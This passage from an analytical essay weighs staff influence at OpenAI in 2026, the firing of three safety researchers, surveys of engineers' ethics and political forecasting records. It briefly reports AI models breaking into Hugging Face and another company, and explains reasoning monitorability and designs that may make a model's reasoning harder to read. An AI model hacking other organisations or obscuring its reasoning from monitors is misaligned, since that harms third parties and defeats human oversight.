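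The spokesperson's explanation is plausible for the two bills. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI would have looked reckless if it had fought a bill on independent auditing. It had also brought in METR to investigate the break-in, and a company that has to accept outside investigators may want a law that makes its competitors accept them too. People close to the AI companies told Curi that executives now see some regulation as inevitable and focus on shaping it. A company that backs a bill at the last moment may be doing so only because it expects the bill to pass.

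Public opinion pointed the same way. An Associated Press-NORC poll published in early October found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Majorities in every party agreed that it was too fast, according to josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*. OpenAI had made its decisions before the poll came out, but opinion that lopsided would have taken more than a week to form.

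The cancelled donation is better evidence of staff influence. Researchers had criticised this particular group, and Brockman could stop the money himself without waiting for a legislature. No security incident forced him to. But the midterm elections were five weeks away, and giving millions to a pro-AI group might have made OpenAI a target, so he could have made the same decision based on the polls alone.

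One of Meta's models also hacked another company that summer, and Meta faced the same voters and Congress as OpenAI, but Zuckerberg responded with an essay playing down common fears about AI. The incidents and the polls were therefore not enough by themselves to change an AI executive's position, so OpenAI's staff may have made the difference there. The comparison is weak, though, because Meta's break-in came later than OpenAI's and no shareholder or employee can remove Zuckerberg.

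### The complaint from Washington

Some people in Washington believe the researchers have had a large effect and regret it. A source close to the administration told Curi that OpenAI was "no longer seen as or acting as a leader in driving policy", and that its researchers had "neutered" it. Policymakers were also frustrated with AI companies that opposed a proposal at one point and supported it at another. A White House official disagreed about OpenAI, calling it an incredible partner and pointing to the September accord.

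This is useful evidence because the source had no wish to flatter the researchers. But it is one anonymous opinion, from a person close to an administration that preferred voluntary standards. Such a person may think OpenAI looks weak if it stops fighting state bills, while a legislator in Illinois could think the company has finally become reasonable.

The complaint about inconsistency is stronger. A senator who negotiates a clause with OpenAI's lobbyists needs to know that the company will still support it next month. If the researchers can force a change of position after the negotiation, she has reason to stop negotiating, and the researchers lose a possible way to shape the law. They could reduce this problem by arguing about a bill inside the company before its lobbyists commit to a position, but management would have to tell them about the bill early enough.

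Losing a leader in driving policy isn't obviously bad for the public, though. People who think elected institutions should decide policy might prefer AI companies to have less influence over it. They would have the same reservation about the researchers, who are also unelected, unless the researchers were only persuading their employer to stop obstructing a legislature.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

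On 1 October, the day after news of Brockman's cancelled donation, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang had co-led a programme that set out the evidence on whether models were safe. In a letter published a week later, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three wrote that Wang had also coined the term "pacing".

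OpenAI said an investigation had found that the fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no details in public. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it didn't link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. In the statement quoted by Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said its work depended on "a high degree of trust".

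The researchers' accounts are more specific:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter adds that the company was still working out its internal policies while the investigation was going on.
- Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
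- Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He said that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that senior people at OpenAI had supported the work. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

Many models write out their reasoning in words before they answer. Monitorability is how well people or other programs can read that reasoning for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. Some newer designs may make the reasoning harder to read. On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, had published an article about security concerns over a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. The three denied leaking the story and said it had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

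Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this who is right, and both accounts could be largely true. Researchers who deal with outsiders every day may break a rule that nobody used to enforce, and a company may enforce it only against people who have become inconvenient. OpenAI also had a legitimate reason to be nervous about Balesni's work, because an employee who discusses model designs with competitors could accidentally reveal something valuable. But if Wang's account is accurate, she did roughly what a security department would want. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by showing its findings to someone independent.

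The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee on which Kolter and Christiano sit. They were sensible to write to people with some formal authority, though it isn't obvious that any of these bodies can do anything about a dismissal. Instead of asking for their jobs back, they asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, to avoid making its models any harder to monitor, and to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access.

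The last request matters for everyone still at the company. The three wrote that if last month's normal conduct is now a reason for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Employees who don't know what is allowed will probably be very cautious, so OpenAI can discourage a great deal of contact with outsiders by firing three people, whether or not it means to.

The dismissals also show that some employees have much more leverage than others. A company may hesitate to upset someone whose departure would delay its next model, but losing a safety researcher need not delay a launch and may even speed it up. Safety staff therefore depend on colleagues the company is less willing to lose to speak up for them. Wang seems to have understood this, since she urged OpenAI's employees to "take a stand now". The letter ends with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan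 that employees posted in November 2023 when they were trying to bring Altman back. At that time, they had the support of almost the entire company and an offer of jobs from Microsoft.

### Which changes have lasted

| Change | How it stands | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Google let its Maven contract lapse, 2018–19 | Lasting, though other companies took over the work | Small contract; fear of bad publicity |
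| Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons, 2018 | Reversed in February 2025 | Reputation with customers |
| OpenAI's support for state bills, 2026 | Lasting where a bill becomes law; otherwise undecided | Break-ins; regulation on its way; rules that also bind competitors |
| Brockman's cancelled donation, 2026 | Undecided, since he could give later | Public opinion before an election |
| Evaluators' access to OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Undecided | Break-ins; pressure from Congress |
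| US support for tools to pace AI | Undecided; a voluntary accord on audits so far | Break-ins; public opinion |

The Maven protest is the only case in the table where staff pressure is clearly the main cause. It also has the fewest competing explanations, since little else was affecting Google's military work at the time. So much happened at once in 2026 that it is unclear how much employees influenced the outcomes, though they probably had some influence on the donation and the state bills.

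Managers could reverse a company's voluntary concessions whenever the staff who care about them are too few or too frightened to object. Google's managers could delete the weapons pledge, and OpenAI's could withdraw the access they have promised to evaluators. But if a company's support helps to pass a law, only a legislature or a court can undo the law. Employees therefore have good reason to use their leverage, while they still have it, to influence what their company tells legislators.

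State laws on AI aren't completely safe either, because the Senate's draft of September 2026 would override them. If the draft advances, OpenAI will have to decide whether to defend rules it has only just accepted. Its researchers would then have three fewer colleagues to help them win the same argument again.

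## What surveys and track records show about experts' political judgement

Historians write about Szilard, Song Jian and Sutskever because their stories are dramatic, and they rarely write books about physicists who quietly gave ministers good advice. So case histories can show how technical people go wrong, but not whether they go wrong more often than lawyers or economists would. Surveys and forecasting records cover many more people, but they mostly measure things close to political awareness, such as how much engineers care about the public and how well experts predict events, rather than political awareness itself.

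### Whether engineering students stop caring

For *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech followed 326 engineering students at MIT, Smith College, Olin College and the University of Massachusetts from their first year until eighteen months after graduation. She asked them how much a successful career depends on professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. She also asked how much they personally cared about improving society, being active in their community, promoting racial understanding and helping people in need. She averaged those four answers into a score for "social consciousness".

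The social consciousness score fell from 2.94 to 2.74 on a four-point scale, about as much as if one student in five had lowered every answer by one step. *Trained to Disengage?* (Cech, 2010), an earlier analysis of 245 students, found larger drops on two of the career questions. By the third year, students' rating of the importance of understanding how people use machines had fallen from 4.28 to 3.55 out of 5, and their rating of the importance of understanding technology's consequences had fallen from 4.39 to 3.94. Graduates who took engineering jobs didn't regain the interest they had lost.

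Cech blamed a culture that treats public welfare as a distraction from "real" engineering. Students who thought in their first year that their programme took ethics and policy seriously tended to lose less interest later. But in the 2010 analysis, the programme's emphasis, gender and college together explained only about 6% of the variation in how students' social consciousness changed. Cech also did not compare engineering students with history or law students, and students in any subject may become less idealistic at university.

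*Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students* (Howland, Jesiek and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of her study at four other American universities and found no decline. Among 278 students who answered in both 2015 and 2019, the score on four questions nearly identical to hers went from 2.97 to 2.95. Students came to attach more importance to keeping up with politics, perhaps because of the 2016 presidential election, and more of them rejected the idea that an engineer's first duty is to the employer. They had volunteered for a survey about ethics, though, so they may have cared more than most. They still ranked social considerations last of seven factors in engineering work, behind cost and ease of manufacture, each time they were asked.

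Howland and colleagues also cite research from 2000 that found engineering students less committed to social action than students of other subjects. Engineering may attract people who are already less interested, rather than change them.

None of this measures political skill. Szilard cared deeply about the public but still misjudged what James Byrnes wanted. Cech's question about how people use machines comes closest to measuring political awareness, because an engineer who doesn't think about their use is unlikely to foresee what a police force will do with her software.

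### What software engineers do about their worries

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about their work, and what they did next. They received 115 replies in the summer of 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Seventeen people worried about military uses, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance. The researchers recruited partly through online groups for people interested in software ethics, so they couldn't estimate how common such worries are.

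The engineers found it much easier to fix a fault than to challenge something the company wanted. When one reported a possible error in software for simulating construction cranes, his company investigated enthusiastically because several cranes had recently been in serious accidents. He later objected to a feature that would round off the coordinates of houses and so wrongly deny some owners insurance. He suggested adding a third answer, "check further", for houses near a boundary. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. An engineer at a payday lender thought objecting was pointless because it would have meant asking the founders to close the business.

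Some researchers and engineers handled their ethical concerns quite shrewdly. A machine learning researcher feared that his team's work on identifying faces would be used for surveillance. He wanted to switch to verification, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person. He raised his ethical concerns with management, but he also told them that the team was short of staff and that verification was easier, and he got his way. An engineer working on hospital software refused to rush out an update that might endanger patients. He told his manager to write him up or fire him, and the company reconsidered. Others resigned, and their companies hired replacements.

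Money and immigration rules limited what people could risk. Workers in the United States on H-1B visas may have to leave the country if they lose their job and can't quickly find another. Only one interviewee mentioned forming a union, and he had tried to organise one by himself.

Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers need more power, not just more help in spotting problems. This supports the structural explanation, but the evidence comes only from the engineers' own accounts, and an engineer who argued badly may sincerely remember having had no chance. The researcher who changed his team's project shows that choosing the right argument can help, at least when the company loses little by agreeing.

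A larger survey suggests that many developers don't resist. Researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo surveyed 421 developers in 2024 and found that more than half regretted the social impact of something they had worked on at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). Even so, 74% would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties". *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) found that most of the Silicon Valley developers surveyed recognised that their products could affect civil liberties and political debate, but often faced pressure from their superiors. Most of these developers can foresee the harm, so better foresight alone wouldn't change much.

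### Whom AI researchers trust to govern

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The researchers had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, and little in national militaries. In a survey of the American public a year earlier, the US military was near the top of the institutions people trusted.

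The researchers were asked whose intentions they trusted, so their trust in bodies like the United Nations doesn't necessarily make them naive. The United Nations has discussed autonomous weapons for years without banning them, but a person can reasonably trust it while knowing that it has few means of making anyone obey.

The newest large survey, published in March 2026 in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues), has more than 4,000 respondents. The team at University College London collected the answers in summer 2024, according to *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same research. Much has happened since then, including the break-ins by AI models in 2026, so researchers may have changed their minds.

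Researchers also disagreed among themselves. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 25% of researchers in industry thought companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academic researchers agreed with the public, and were even more likely to say companies should need the creator's explicit permission. People who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to want fast development. The survey's organisers complained that this range of opinion was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

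Industry and the public differ by only five percentage points on training data. On broader questions, however, *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) found that AI developers' values and political leanings differ significantly from the public's. Developers might therefore make different choices from the public, though this doesn't make their judgement worse.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose between possible arrangements for governing AI. They generally preferred government authority to private authority. People who trusted technology companies had a weaker preference, but even they leaned slightly towards government.

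### How well political experts predict

If technical people are worse at politics than political experts, it matters how good the political experts are. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent cold war analysts disagreed about how it was going and what would happen next. They couldn't all be right, so Tetlock began to score experts' forecasts.

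Philip Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and collected their forecasts for nearly two decades. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most questions had three possible answers, for example that a country's military spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. The experts gave each answer a probability, more than 80,000 in all.

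Tetlock's basic score added up the squared gaps between each probability an expert gave and what happened, counting 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better, and overconfidence raises the score. Somebody who knows nothing and gives three answers one third each scores about 0.67 whatever happens. An expert who gives 80% to one answer and 10% to each of the others scores 0.06 if the first answer comes true and 1.46 if it doesn't. That expert has to be right about 57% of the time to match the person who knows nothing.

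The average expert forecast political outcomes roughly as well as someone who assigned equal chances to each, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. Specialists did barely better than well-informed people forecasting outside their own field. Experts who explained everything with one big theory did worse than those who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves.

Tetlock's results weaken the view that technical people are unusually naive, although he wasn't comparing scientists with politicians and many of his questions were hard. If a specialist on the Soviet Union could barely make better predictions than a well-read outsider, a physicist who followed the news might not have been at much of a disadvantage. The results also suggest a particular danger for technical people, who may be tempted to explain a whole society with one model, as Song Jian did.

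Some people do predict politics well. In forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011, Tetlock and his colleagues identified "superforecasters", volunteers who were consistently more accurate than the rest. They tended to be comfortable with numbers and to revise their estimates often in small steps, both of which a technical education could well encourage.

### Forecasts of AI

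Superforecasters have done less well on AI. The writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with eighteen months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and Todd thinks a reader who took their six-month predictions to mean six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

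| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, more optimistic than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, again well above average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
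| Combined yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, with hundreds of other important open problems solved by October |

The forecasters in the last row were more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences, and their median guess about their own technology was wrong by about 28 years. Todd didn't do much better. He gave the same event a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

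Todd's "almost everyone" is too strong for some shorter forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median prediction in one survey was mostly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low by about 13 percentage points on a test of simple computer tasks and by 20 on a test of hacking skill.

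These results are also less independent than they look. AI progress sped up after 2024, and Todd says forecasters weren't sure whether the faster trend would last. Anyone who predicted that it would did well on most of these questions. The company leaders may have known more than anyone else, since they could see unreleased models and knew how much computing power they had ordered. But they also had a financial reason to predict fast progress, and we can't tell from one fast period which of these explains their success.

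### Why forecasting politics is different

A person who can predict a model's test score may still be unable to predict what Congress will do about it. Test scores often follow a trend that depends on computing power and research, and the company being forecast controls much of both. A politician can read the same forecast and change course because of it. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, the outcome depended on how Microsoft and the staff would react to the board and to each other, and there was no trend from which to predict those reactions.

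Forecasters also did fairly well on one question about AI's effects on society. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. But a forecast of little economic change is usually right, so this is weak evidence that they understand how AI will change the economy.

People who want to steer a technology need conditional forecasts, which are especially hard to check. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, distinguishes ordinary questions, such as whether the Democrats will win the next election, from conditional ones, such as how a Democratic win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A researcher considering resigning in protest needs to know what will happen if she resigns and if she stays, but she will see only one of those outcomes.

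Suppose an adviser says that a public letter from staff would raise a safety bill's chance of passing from 20% to 35%. If the staff don't write the letter, nobody finds out whether the 35% was right. If they write it and the bill fails, both numbers could still have been correct. Judging the adviser would require dozens of similar cases. The Franck Report's advice is hard to judge for the same reason. The report correctly predicted an arms race, but its advice depended on whether a demonstration of the bomb would have made an agreement more likely, and we can't learn that from history.

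Alexander reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that it is still unclear how well they handle conditional ones. A researcher can therefore get a good estimate of whether a bill will pass without knowing much about politics. She may still have to work out, alone or with a lobbyist's help, what she could do to change the result.

### Two races based on mistakes

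Technical experts have helped to start at least two arms races because they overestimated a rival. The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable at first. German chemists had discovered fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 Einstein told President Roosevelt, in a letter Szilard helped to write, that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Szilard and his colleagues could judge that Germany was capable of trying to build a bomb, but they couldn't know that its leaders would decide against a full-scale effort in June 1942, partly because they expected it to take too long to affect the war.

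The Manhattan Project kept growing, and in its most expensive year it cost about 0.4% of the American economy. In January 1944 British intelligence told the Americans that Germany was doing no large-scale work on a bomb, and papers captured in Strasbourg that November confirmed it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that Germany had given up, but almost none of his colleagues did. Secrecy kept many of them from finding out, so they weren't all naive. Some who did know had found other reasons to continue.

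The second race began after the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. That November the Gaither committee, a group of scientists, businessmen and defence specialists, warned President Eisenhower that the United States could soon be dangerously exposed. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred missiles by about 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Air Force, worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem. He didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it.

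By Ellsberg's account, new intelligence in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental ballistic missiles, while the United States had about forty. Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

Eisenhower judged the missile gap better than many of the experts. He had secret photographs from spy planes and doubted that the gap existed. But other politicians did no better than the scientists. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and the mistake helped to start a missile build-up. His administration went on to build about a thousand new missiles even after the evidence for the gap had disappeared.

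Technical knowledge did little to prevent either mistake, because the experts needed to know what a secretive foreign government had decided to do. Experts don't always exaggerate. General Groves thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build an atomic bomb, while the scientists in Chicago had said three or four. Their estimate depended mostly on physics and industry, which they understood well. AI researchers who want to move quickly because of China face a harder question, since they need to know what Chinese leaders and companies intend to do as well as what they can build.

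### Technically trained politicians

Another way to test technical people's judgement is to see how they govern once elected. Places that elect engineers may differ from places that elect lawyers, so economists often look at very close elections. If an engineer beats a lawyer by fifty votes in one town and loses by fifty in another, the outcome is nearly random, and such towns should otherwise be similar on average. But engineers who run for office may also be younger than their opponents or belong to different parties, so even this method can't isolate the effect of an engineering degree.

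Studies of whether educated politicians perform better have reached conflicting results. In *Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (2011), the economists Timothy Besley, José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol studied more than a thousand national leaders from 1875 to 2004, including cases where a leader died or fell ill, and found that economies grew faster under more educated leaders. In *What Good Is a College Degree?* (2016), Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu used evidence that included corruption audits of Brazilian towns, and found that politicians with degrees performed about the same as those without, or worse. Both studies count a degree in law the same as one in physics, so they offer little evidence about technical training.

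Engineers can learn to win power. All nine men who sat on China's top leadership body, the Politburo Standing Committee, after the party congress of 2002 had trained as engineers. Rising through the Communist Party over decades had required them to understand who makes decisions and what those people want, but once in power they kept the one-child policy.
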